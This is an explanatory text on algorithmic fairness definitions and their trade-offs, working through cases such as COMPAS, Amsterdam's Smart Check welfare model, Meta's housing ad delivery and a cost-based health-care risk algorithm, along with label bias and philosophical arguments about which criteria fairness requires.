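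Finding the worst-treated group is also computationally hard. Eighteen yes-or-no attributes produce more than 260,000 combinations. Kearns and colleagues proved that the search is as hard as a learning problem that no known algorithm always solves quickly, but ordinary learning algorithms often succeed in practice. Kearns and colleagues' training method is a game in which a Learner proposes a classifier, an Auditor finds the group with the worst violation, and the Learner adjusts. On a dataset about crime in American communities, the method approximately equalized false positive rates across groups defined by 18 protected attributes, and the classifiers were still useful.

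#### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues applied the same idea to calibration at about the same time. Multicalibration requires a score to be approximately calibrated within every group in a large collection, including overlapping groups. Suppose everyone in the four groups above has a score of 0.5, and the outcome occurs for 60% of Black men and white women but only 40% of Black women and white men. The score is calibrated for each race and each gender, because the outcome occurs for 50% of each, but it is not calibrated for any of the four intersections.

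An algorithm for multicalibration searches for a group and a score level where the predictions are wrong on average, corrects them, and repeats. Here it would change the scores to 0.6 and 0.4, which lowers the mean squared error from 0.25 to 0.24. Each correction lowers this error, so the process eventually stops. Unlike many fairness requirements, multicalibration usually makes predictions more accurate.

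Multicalibration does not resolve the conflict with error rates, though. Before the correction, Black men and Black women without the outcome both had an average score of 0.5. Afterwards, the men average 0.6 and the women 0.4. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem shows that some such gap is unavoidable. The same conflict arises for every pair of groups with different base rates, and covering more groups adds more such pairs. Multicalibration also depends on the recorded outcomes. If police arrest one group's offenders more often, a multicalibrated score will reproduce that difference.

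## What happens when a model is changed to satisfy one definition?

To satisfy a chosen definition of fairness, a developer can change the training data (pre-processing), the training objective (in-processing) or the finished model's outputs (post-processing). Because the definitions conflict, reducing the disparity between groups under one definition usually increases it under another. The change may also make the model less accurate or leave some people worse off.

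### Three places to intervene

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, describes a standard method for each. For the training data, Kamiran and Calders proposed reweighting, which makes some examples count for more than others so that group and outcome become unrelated. People in group g with outcome y receive the weight

P(G = g) × P(Y = y) / P(G = g, Y = y).

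Reweighting the Broward County data gives Black reoffenders a weight of 0.91 and white reoffenders 1.18, while Black non-reoffenders get 1.10 and white non-reoffenders 0.88. The weighted reoffending rate is then 46.6% in both groups, so a model trained on the weighted data is less likely to score the groups differently.

Adversarial debiasing, from Zhang and colleagues (2018), changes the objective. They train the predictor alongside a second model, the adversary, which predicts each person's group from the predictor's output. Training penalizes the predictor when the adversary is correct. If the adversary can do no better than chance, the output carries no information about the group, so the predictor satisfies independence.

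Both methods require control over training. Broward County bought a finished score, so it could only have adjusted the outputs.

### Adjusting the outputs

Hardt and colleagues designed the best-known adjustment, which aims for equalized odds. It uses a person's existing prediction and group to produce a new prediction, sometimes partly at random. The developer needs past outcomes to choose the adjustment, but needs no further information about the person to apply it.

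A decision rule for a group can be plotted as a point on a graph, with its false positive rate on the horizontal axis and its true positive rate on the vertical axis. When the prediction is yes or no, there are four possible rules that don't use randomness.

| | Black defendants (FPR, true positive rate) | White defendants (FPR, true positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
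| Keep the predictions | 44.8%, 72.0% | 23.5%, 52.3% |
| Reverse the predictions | 55.2%, 28.0% | 76.5%, 47.7% |
| Flag everyone | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |

By choosing among these options at random, the developer can reach any point inside the four-sided figure they form. Equalized odds requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two groups' figures overlap. The developer picks the point in the overlap where errors do the least harm. Finding it means solving a linear program with four unknowns: the probabilities of flagging a person with a high score and a person with a low score in each group.

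If both kinds of error cost the same, the best shared point for COMPAS is an FPR of 38.3% and a true positive rate of 61.6%. The county could reach it in two steps:

1. Remove the flag from 14.5% of the Black defendants with higher scores, chosen at random. This is about 316 people, and it reduces both rates for Black defendants by 14.5%.
2. Flag 19.4% of the white defendants with low scores, chosen at random. This is about 311 people, and it moves both rates for white defendants 19.4% of the way to 100%.

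Error rates are now equal, but accuracy has fallen from 65.1% to 61.6%. The PPV is still 63% for Black defendants but has dropped from 59% to 51% for white defendants, so the gap has tripled, in line with the accounting identity. About 221 of the newly flagged white defendants would not have reoffended, and they differ from others with low scores only in having been picked by lottery.

Using the full score instead of two labels wastes less information. Each threshold gives an FPR and a true positive rate, and plotting these pairs produces the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A lottery can reach points between two thresholds by always flagging people above both, never flagging people below both, and flagging a random share of the rest. At the stricter COMPAS cut-off that Flores and colleagues tried, between 7 and 8, Black defendants had an FPR of 14% and a true positive rate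 of 38%. Suppose the county flags every Black defendant with a score of 8 to 10 and a random 31% of those with scores of 5 to 7. Their FPR falls to about 23.5%, matching white defendants, and their true positive rate is about 49%. Removing flags at random from all Black defendants with scores of 5 to 10 would reach the same FPR with a true positive rate of only 38%.

Even with the full score, equalized odds requires the groups to have the same true and false positive rates, and those rates must lie under both groups' ROC curves. The group that the score predicts worst therefore limits performance for everyone. Equal opportunity is less demanding because one fixed threshold per group can achieve it without randomizing decisions.

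Hardt and colleagues estimated what satisfying different definitions would cost a lender, using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. They assumed a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. One threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the profit from the most profitable set of thresholds, while equal opportunity earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalized odds cost much more than equal opportunity because the lender could no longer benefit from the score's greater accuracy for white borrowers. Hardt and colleagues recommend adjusting outputs only when investing in better features and more data is no longer an option.

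### A different threshold for each group

Corbett-Davies and colleagues asked which rule a court should use if it wants to prevent as much violent crime as possible while meeting a fairness constraint. Let p be a defendant's risk of committing a violent crime, d the chance that the rule detains them, and c the cost of detaining one person, measured in violent crimes prevented. The rule's benefit is the average of

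d × (p − c).

Detaining someone adds to this average only if p is greater than c. Without a constraint, the best rule therefore detains everyone whose risk is above c, whatever their race.

Under demographic parity, the best rule detains the same share of each group, starting with the riskiest people. Since the groups have different distributions of risk, their cut-offs differ. The best rule under equal false positive rates also sets a different cut-off for each group. Suppose a rule detains some lower-risk people while releasing higher-risk people in the same group. Swapping equal numbers of them lowers the false positive rate, because fewer of the people detained would have avoided committing a violent crime. The court can then detain more people before the rate returns to its old level, including more who would have committed a violent crime. The court can improve any rule without a clean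 cut-off in each group this way. Under conditional statistical parity, the cut-off also depends on the factors that the court considers legitimate, such as prior convictions.

To measure the downside of satisfying a fairness definition, Corbett-Davies and colleagues trained their own risk model on 3,377 Broward County defendants and compared rules that each detained 30% of them.

| Constraint | Estimated increase in violent crime by released defendants | Share of detainees whom the unconstrained rule would release |
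|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 9% | 17% |
| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Conditional statistical parity (prior convictions) | 4% | 10% |

The unconstrained rule, however, detained Black defendants at a higher rate than white defendants, both overall (40% versus 18%) and among people with no later arrest for a violent crime (32% versus 14%).

Equal base rates would not usually remove these disparities, because one group's risks could still be more spread out than the other's.

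These estimates count only immediate effects and treat a new arrest as a crime. They also assume that detention harms every defendant equally and that the court can only jail or release them. Corbett-Davies and colleagues note that social services or supervision outside jail might be more effective and more equitable. A court would also need to know whether the law permits a separate threshold for each race.

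### Levelling down

The equalized-odds adjustment for COMPAS flags 311 more white defendants, which brings the two groups' error rates together but does not in itself spare any Black defendant. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down, which means making a better-served group worse off for the sake of equality without helping anyone else. For example, when a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them all. Philosophers had long objected to egalitarianism on the grounds that, if only equality matters, a change that harms some people and benefits nobody can count as an improvement. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) cites versions of this objection by Parfit and Crisp.

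Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a lung cancer screening system that misses more future cancers in Black patients than in white patients. The developers can relabel borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. If a gap remains, they can close it by relabeling some white patients as low risk. This leaves more white patients with undetected cancers and helps no Black patients.

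Developers can lower one group's rate without intending to. A parity constraint requires two groups' rates to be equal but doesn't set how high they should be, and developers usually pick the most accurate model that meets the constraint. Changing the model's least certain decisions reduces accuracy the least. Both groups include such decisions, so the most accurate solution usually raises one group's rate and lowers the other's.

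When Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, two widely used fairness libraries, parity came partly from gains for one sex and partly from losses for the other. This shows that levelling down is common in standard tools, but it doesn't show that the losses were avoidable. They also cite Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods in computer vision lowered the average true positive rate for every group. Hardt and colleagues saw a mild case in their credit data, where equalized odds made lending more cautious and loans slightly harder to get for reliable borrowers of all races.

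Under a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice, Meta adjusts who sees housing advertisements so that the audience's mix of race and sex is closer to that of the users who could have seen them. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran 36 pairs of identical advertisements with and without the adjustment. It worked as intended for race, reducing the mismatch from more than 10% to less than 10% in all 18 pairs used to measure it. But the advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching each person rose by 12%. For a hair product advertisement that would otherwise have gone mostly to Black women, both groups in the comparison lost exposure in four of six pairs.

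Six pairs is a small sample, but the drop in overall reach is based on all 36. The drop was also avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the same budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, they usually reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

#### Replies to the objection

*Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) points out that some losses follow from scarcity. The COMPAS adjustment removes 316 flags and adds 311. If Broward County had a fixed number of supervision places and had to fill them, it could flag fewer Black defendants only by flagging more white defendants. That would be redistribution, and the objection would be much weaker. The objection remains strong where one group's loss frees nothing for the other, as in the cancer example.

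Levelling down can also have indirect benefits. Mittelstadt and colleagues describe how Benton County, Oregon, suspended all marriage licenses during a dispute over same-sex marriage to pressure the state. A developer could similarly hold back a model's performance for the best-served group until the model works acceptably for everyone. However, Mittelstadt and colleagues find that developers of fair models rarely offer such reasons or report each group's results in enough detail for anyone to judge them.

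They propose replacing equality with a minimum standard for every group. On census income data, they raised women's rate of favorable predictions to match men's without lowering the men's rate. This approach is usually less accurate for the same degree of equality. For COMPAS, a maximum FPR of 23.5% would leave predictions for white defendants unchanged. Black defendants would face something like the two-threshold lottery, which misses about half of Black reoffenders instead of 28%.

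Egalitarians can accept such a minimum too. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* combines equality with a minimum for each group, which rules out levelling down. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that "levelling up" does not specify which rate should have a minimum. Requiring that a minimum share of people get loans is different from requiring that a minimum share of reliable borrowers get them, so a developer still has to choose between definitions.

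### Output adjustment in eight domains

In September 2026, Narla published a test of whether output adjustment works reliably outside the few datasets that most fairness research uses. The study applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer, which sets a separate threshold for each group, following Hardt and colleagues, to eight cases: criminal justice, income, law school, consumer credit, agricultural lending, a benchmark collection, healthcare and education. Two of the eight used the same law school data. Narla tested two or three types of model in each case, for a total of 21 combinations, and measured the difference in flagging rates between the groups that each model flagged most and least often, before and after imposing demographic parity.

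The gap shrank in 12 of the 21 combinations. The adjustment helped more often when the initial gap was larger. It reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 combinations that started above 20 percentage points, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 5 points. The gap fell from 35 points to 3 in one law school model and rose from 0.9 points to 3.1 in an agricultural lending model.

Most of the largest failures seem to be measurement problems. The COMPAS test data included seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant, and these tiny groups determined the reported gaps. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, 13 of the 14 large gaps shrank. The other gap, in a model of student performance, grew from 24 points to 36 because Narla had set the thresholds on data that the model had already memorized. With thresholds set on fresh data, it fell to under 1 point.

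The evidence that adjustment harms models that are already nearly fair is weaker. All four of those combinations come from two lending datasets, and every gap stayed below 10 points, a level researchers often treat as acceptable. A gap that starts close to zero also can't shrink much.

The loss of accuracy varied widely. On the law school data, three models reduced the gap by about the same amount, but one lost 16 percentage points of accuracy and another lost 1. Before adjustment, a consumer credit model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quarter as for the highest. Afterwards the ratio was close to 1, but the model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every quarter, up from under 4% overall, when only 20% actually defaulted. The fairness constraint may not be the main cause of this apparent levelling down, because the adjusted models were also optimized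 for a different measure of accuracy, which gives more weight to catching rare outcomes. Narla did not test the two changes separately.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for real decisions and let outsiders examine the results. When a resident applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to investigate further. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The model, Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to take over the first screening. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a higher share of those cases, avoid bias and outperform its caseworkers. It also wanted to avoid a repeat of the national childcare benefits scandal.

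The city chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that shows how much each input adds to a score. Smart Check used 15 inputs, including past benefits, total assets and the number of registered addresses. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as likely proxies such as postal codes. Applications with a score above 0.56 went to investigators. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). These data had two weaknesses. The label "investigation-worthy" depended partly on earlier staff's judgment. It also applied to more than half of the training cases, while caseworkers flagged about 7% of people in practice.

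#### The definition and the first results

The city decided to equalize the false positive share, the fraction of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations are harmful, so groups should share the burden equally. It rejected comparing groups by predictive value because it considered that approach too focused on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the original model.

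| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| FPR | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| PPV | 60.4% | 66.7% |

As with COMPAS, the group with the higher false positive rate also had the higher PPV. The figures imply that 47% of Dutch and 60% of non-Dutch applicants in these data counted as investigation-worthy. The city's definition is weaker than it may sound, because the false positive share equals FPR × (1 − p), where p is the base rate. With these base rates and equal shares, non-Dutch applicants who had done nothing wrong would still be flagged about 1.3 times as often as their Dutch counterparts.

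The city then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, without affecting the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. The city took the unusual step of testing its caseworkers in the same way, and found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, but were less biased overall than the model.

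#### Reweighting and the live pilot

The city reweighted the training data to correct the bias by nationality. Among cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to Western nationals and less to non-Western nationals, and it did the reverse among the other cases. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal. But the gap in predictive value grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants. The city had tried to correct only the bias by nationality, and it later said its analysis had not considered whether applicants had children.

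The city stated in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and was better than staff at identifying which applications to investigate. It also stressed that the model only gave advice. One employee would check each flag, a second would investigate and a third would make the final decision.

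The Participation Council, a committee of welfare recipients and advocates, had persuaded the city to drop some inputs, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the project. It considered the model disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that reweighting by nationality could leave migrant women, or migrant women in particular neighborhoods, exposed to bias that would be hard to detect.

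In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model. This pilot ran from April to July according to the Dutch Algorithm Register, and from June to August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model led to more investigations instead of fewer, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants.

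The model may have flagged too many people for investigation because it was trained on data in which most cases were worth investigating, then used on a population in which few were. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher threshold could have fixed this. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it may be chance. For example, if half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of applicants, a 22% difference between the sexes would be within the normal margin of error.

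#### The decision to stop

The project team wanted about another year of testing. Its manager, Paul de Koning, acknowledged that the city could not "definitely" say the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said an algorithm with "enormous bias" would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

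After stopping Smart Check, Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers, whose decisions it had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. In the Pulitzer Center article, Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, pointed out that returning to the manual process was also a decision, since that process has its own biases. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agreed that the old process discriminated and added that her group had always said so. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed it several times.

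## What if the recorded outcomes are themselves biased?

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on earlier investigators' judgments about which applications deserved investigation, and those judgments may have been wrong. Label bias is systematic error in the recorded outcomes used to train or test a model. Separation and sufficiency both treat the recorded outcome as the truth, so a model can pass either test and still predict the wrong thing.

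COMPAS may have this problem because it counts a new arrest as reoffending. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, argue that a sentencing court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, including one the police never discover. They cite evidence that police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime.

### Equal offending, unequal arrests

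Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 people, and 400 people in each group commit a crime. Police arrest 80% of offenders in group A, 40% in group B, and no innocent people. A system flags 60% of offenders and 20% of innocent people in both groups, and flagged offenders are no more likely to be arrested than other offenders. The system satisfies every group definition when measured against crimes, but an auditor has only the arrest records.

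| | A, true | B, true | A, from arrests | B, from arrests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 40% | 40% | 32% | 16% |
| FPR | 20% | 20% | 25% | 31% |
| FNR | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| PPV | 67% | 67% | 53% | 27% |

In group B, 840 people were not arrested, of whom 600 are innocent and 240 are offenders the police missed. The system flags 120 of the innocent people and 144 of the missed offenders, so its FPR appears to be 264/840, or 31%. The auditor would conclude that the system is unfair to group B, although it treats the groups identically.

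Correcting this apparent unfairness would make the system unfair to innocent people in group A. To bring both groups' measured FPR to 25% while keeping the FNR at 40%, the system would have to flag 122 innocent people in group A but only 66 in group B. It would then satisfy equalized odds on the arrest data, but its actual FPR would be 20% for group A and 11% for group B.

Calibration fails in a similar way. If a score is calibrated to arrests, police arrest 30% of the people who score 0.3. Police catch 80% of offenders in group A and 40% in group B, so 37.5% of the people with this score in group A commit a crime, compared with 75% in group B.

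Nobody knows how much of this applies to Broward County. If Black and white defendants reoffended equally often, police must have arrested Black reoffenders about 1.3 times as often as white reoffenders to produce the recorded base rates of 51.4% and 39.4%. In that case, if the chance of arrest did not depend on the score, then among defendants with higher scores, white defendants were about 22% more likely than Black defendants to commit a new crime. Northpointe's claim that a higher score meant the same thing for both groups would then be wrong, but the gap in false negative rates that ProPublica reported would be unchanged.

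### A health-care algorithm that predicted cost

Label bias in arrests is hard to measure because no one has a record of undetected crimes. In health care, researchers can sometimes compare the recorded outcome with a measure closer to the outcome they care about. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, did this for a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. Health systems apply similar tools to about 200 million people a year, by industry estimates.

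They studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for the program and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia than white patients with the same score.

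The algorithm did not use race. The disparity arose because it predicted patients' medical costs, which developers across the industry used as a proxy for need. Its cost predictions were well calibrated. In the top 5% of scores, Black patients later cost an average of $35,541 and white patients $34,059. But Black patients cost about $1,800 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost understated their needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower costs, including barriers such as transport and work, lower trust in the health system, and discrimination by doctors. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes the algorithm as "competently predicting the wrong thing" and criticizes audits that take a system's objective for granted.

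Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect by simulating a fairer selection. They replaced the healthier white patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Ragnedda and Ruiu attribute this increase to replacing cost with a closer measure of need, but the simulation used patients' actual health, which a real model has to predict. When Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on different labels, the increase was smaller.

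| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of top 3% | Share of all costs in top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the label still nearly doubled the Black share of patients, without any fairness constraint. Doctors' judgment raised it much less. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with the 18.3% that Obermeyer and colleagues would have expected from the scores alone.

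The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. Working with the researchers, it tried a label that combined health and cost, which reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758. This is strong evidence that a better label can remove most of a disparity, but the recorded data must include such a label.

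### Outcomes that nobody observes

Often, many of the people a system judges have no recorded outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them. Researchers call this the problem of selective labels. Amsterdam's training data had the same problem because it covered only applications that staff had chosen to investigate.

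Suppose two groups each have 1,000 loan applicants, of whom 600 would repay. A bank lends to 800 people in group A, of whom 560 repay (70%), but to only 400 people in group B, of whom 340 repay (85%). The records make group B look more reliable, although the groups are equally reliable. The bank lent to 93% of the people in group A who would repay, but to only 57% of those in group B. It cannot calculate these percentages, because it doesn't know whether the people it rejected would have repaid.

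Selective labels therefore prevent the bank from checking some definitions but not others. It can check demographic parity without any outcomes, and it can check whether borrowers in different groups repay equally often. Equal opportunity and equalized odds also require outcomes for rejected applicants. A bank could learn those outcomes by approving some applicants at random, but this is harder to justify in other settings. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) gives the example of deciding bail with a coin toss.

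### Two assumptions about the records

When the truth is unavailable, a choice of fairness definition depends on an assumption about how the records relate to it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the qualities on which an institution wants to base a decision, which they call the construct space, from the data it has, the observed space. A college might care about perseverance, for example, but have only a survey score. They name two assumptions:

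- "What you see is what you get": the data reflect the relevant qualities accurately.
- "We're all equal": the groups are alike in the relevant qualities, so any difference in the data is a distortion.

Friedler and colleagues show that the first assumption supports individual fairness, because under it people who look similar in the data really are similar. The second supports demographic parity. Each definition causes harm when used under the other assumption. If the groups really differ, demographic parity can give members of the better-qualified group worse decisions than less qualified people in the other group. If the data exaggerate a difference, individual fairness carries the exaggeration into the decisions.

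"We're all equal" can also be a moral position, and better data would not settle a disagreement about it. For example, someone may accept that the groups now differ in academic achievement but attribute the difference to circumstances outside people's control, such as the quality of local schools. They may therefore want the college to treat the groups as if they were alike.

Yeom and Tschantz extend the argument to equalized odds and predictive parity. They say that a model amplifies disparity if the shares of each group it flags differ by more than the true gap between the groups. If the groups are equal, avoiding amplification therefore requires demographic parity. If the data are accurate, the true gap is the difference in base rates, and equalized odds prevents amplification because equal error rates keep the gap in flagging from exceeding that difference.

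Predictive parity sets no such limit. COMPAS had fairly similar PPVs across groups, but its flagging rates differed by 24 points when the base rates differed by 12. Yeom and Tschantz treat this as a reason to prefer equalized odds. A defender of predictive parity could reply that amplification is sometimes harmless. If everyone in one group had a 51% risk and everyone in the other had a 39% risk, a court that flagged people above 45% would flag all of the first group and none of the second while holding everyone to the same standard.

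Yeom and Tschantz think neither of these extreme assumptions is likely to be true in practice, and they propose a range of intermediate assumptions about how biased the data are. For example, someone who attributed half of the 12-point gap in Broward County to policing would accept a difference of up to 6 points in flagging rates. The share attributed to bias is difficult to justify, and methods for balancing the definitions against each other do not remove this difficulty. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), which presents one such method, acknowledges that it works on the recorded data and does not undo harm from systematic measurement errors.

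### Testing repairs when the bias is known

In an audit study, researchers send employers fictitious applications that differ in a protected attribute but are otherwise comparable, so "we're all equal" is true by design. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a study that sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of the younger applicants and 14% of the middle-aged and older ones.

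Sariola and colleagues trained models to predict callbacks and tested a common repair, resampling the training data so that both age groups have the same callback rate. The resulting models looked fair by the usual measures. But when the researchers corrected the test labels for age discrimination, they found a disparity of about 10 percentage points.

The usual test missed this because it counted employers' decisions as correct. If an employer called a younger applicant back only because of their age, a model that did the same appeared correct. In one of the paper's examples, a model has a false positive rate of 30% for younger applicants and 20% for older ones. Correcting 20 labels in each group changes these rates to 37.5% and 6.25%, so the gap grows from 10 points to about 31.

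To correct the labels, Sariola and colleagues estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chance of a callback, then changed the most affected labels until the callback rates were equal. Training on corrected labels reduced measured disparities by up to 60% compared with resampling. That comparison probably favors their method, because they also used it to correct the test labels. The audit study shows how much discrimination there was overall, but not which decisions it changed. When they reintroduced selection bias, which most real hiring data contain, a model biased against older applicants could appear biased against younger ones.

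Isley, Gaebler and Goel, in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), instead added a known bias to real data. They took 1,112 applications to a master's program, treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth, and raised men's scores and lowered women's by varying amounts. They then trained models on the altered scores without including gender as an input. But the models used text embeddings (numerical summaries of documents), which still revealed gender almost perfectly. When the average change was 2.5 points on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women remained in the top 20%, and the average true score of the people selected fell.

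Their remedy is to have a language model rate each application on hundreds of expert-chosen criteria, such as coursework and work experience, and to base predictions on those ratings. This reduced the gender disparity and selected better applicants. They prefer it to removing all gender information from the embeddings, which would impose demographic parity and could penalize women if women were better qualified on average.

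### Effects after the decision

Even when the records are accurate, meeting a fairness definition can leave a group worse off later. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank whose borrowers gain credit score points if they repay their loans and lose points if they default.

Suppose repaying a loan raises a borrower's score by 50 points and defaulting lowers it by 100. A loan then raises a borrower's expected score only if their chance of repaying is above 67%. Suppose also that the bank needs a repayment chance of at least 80% to break even, because it loses more from a default than it earns from a repaid loan. In a disadvantaged group of 1,000 people, 200 have a 90% chance of repaying, 200 have a 75% chance and 600 have a 50% chance. The bank lends first to the people most likely to repay.

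| Share of the group receiving loans | Average change in score across the group |
|---|---|
| 20% (the bank's own choice) | +7 |
| 40% | +9.5 |
| 60% | +4.5 |
| 80% | −0.5 |

Demographic parity helps this group if it raises the lending rate to 40%. At 60%, the group gains less than it would have without the constraint, and at 80% its average score falls. Liu and colleagues show that this harm is more likely when the disadvantaged group is small, because raising that group's lending rate then costs the bank less than lowering everyone else's. Neither demographic parity nor equal opportunity is always better for the group. Equal opportunity can cause the same harm, or lead the bank to lend less to the group than it would have without a constraint.

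Label bias strengthens the case for both definitions. If the bank underestimates how often the group repays, it lends too little, so extra loans are more likely to help. In the example, if people recorded as having a 50% chance of repaying really had a 70% chance, each loan to them would raise their expected score by 5 points instead of lowering it by 25.

The model covers only one round of lending and assumes that a refusal leaves a person's score unchanged. Liu and colleagues suggest that a bank or regulator that can predict how loans affect people could directly maximize the group's average score while limiting the bank's loss of profit.

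In November 2026 Valdrighi and colleagues asked when a fairer lending policy would also be better for the lender after loan decisions had changed the applicants. They first considered a policy that improves the position of the worst-off group without lowering any group's acceptance rate. Giving enough weight to fairness benefits the lender if approving disadvantaged applicants at its break-even point makes their future cost to the lender lower than refusing them would. If the policy instead aims for equality and may lower the other group's acceptance rate, the lender's gains on the disadvantaged group must also outweigh its losses on the other. On American credit score data, some policies that gave fairness a small weight were worse for the lender, for fairness or for both than policies that gave it more weight, and better for neither.

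However, borrowers are not necessarily better off when the lender benefits. When Valdrighi and colleagues measured the lender's costs by its prediction errors, those costs sometimes fell because applicants had become less likely to repay.

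## Which definition, if any, does fairness require?

Even with accurate records, someone has to choose among the conflicting definitions, and the theorems contain no moral premises that could settle the choice. Philosophers and legal scholars have therefore argued about which definitions fairness requires. Many treat a definition as a condition that every fair predictor must meet, so a single predictor that is clearly fair but violates the definition would show that fairness does not require it.

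### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, describes such a predictor. Each person receives a coin at random, with a label stating its true chance of landing heads. The people then go at random to room A or room B. The predictor uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other method has a better chance of predicting correctly. The argument is:

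1. If a perfectly fair predictor can violate a criterion, fairness does not require that criterion.
2. The coin predictor is perfectly fair.
3. It can violate every common statistical criterion except calibration within groups.

Fairness therefore requires none of these criteria, except perhaps calibration.

To support the third premise, Hedden puts 20 people in each room. In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the flips match the labels exactly, so that 9 of the 12 coins labeled 0.75 land heads.

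| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |
| FOR | 12.5% | 40% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 60% |
| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

The base rates are equal, so they cannot explain the gaps.

Someone might object that a prediction about a coin cannot be unfair, because nothing depends on it. Hedden replies that we could add prizes and penalties that depend on the prediction, and still nobody would be treated differently because of their room. Another objection is that rooms, unlike races, have no history of oppression and don't affect which coins people hold. Hedden agrees but points out that one counterexample is enough to show that fairness doesn't require a given definition.

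This argument succeeds against the claim that every fair predictor has equal error rates, but not against the narrower claim that fairness requires equal error rates when group membership has shaped people's lives and records. The coin example assigns people to rooms at random, which removes that influence, so it cannot test the narrower claim. Random assignment also produces large gaps only in small groups. If thousands of people went to each room, the error rates would almost match, whereas in Broward County the false positive rates differed by 21 percentage points. Hedden allows that such a gap may be evidence of unfairness, though not unfairness in itself.

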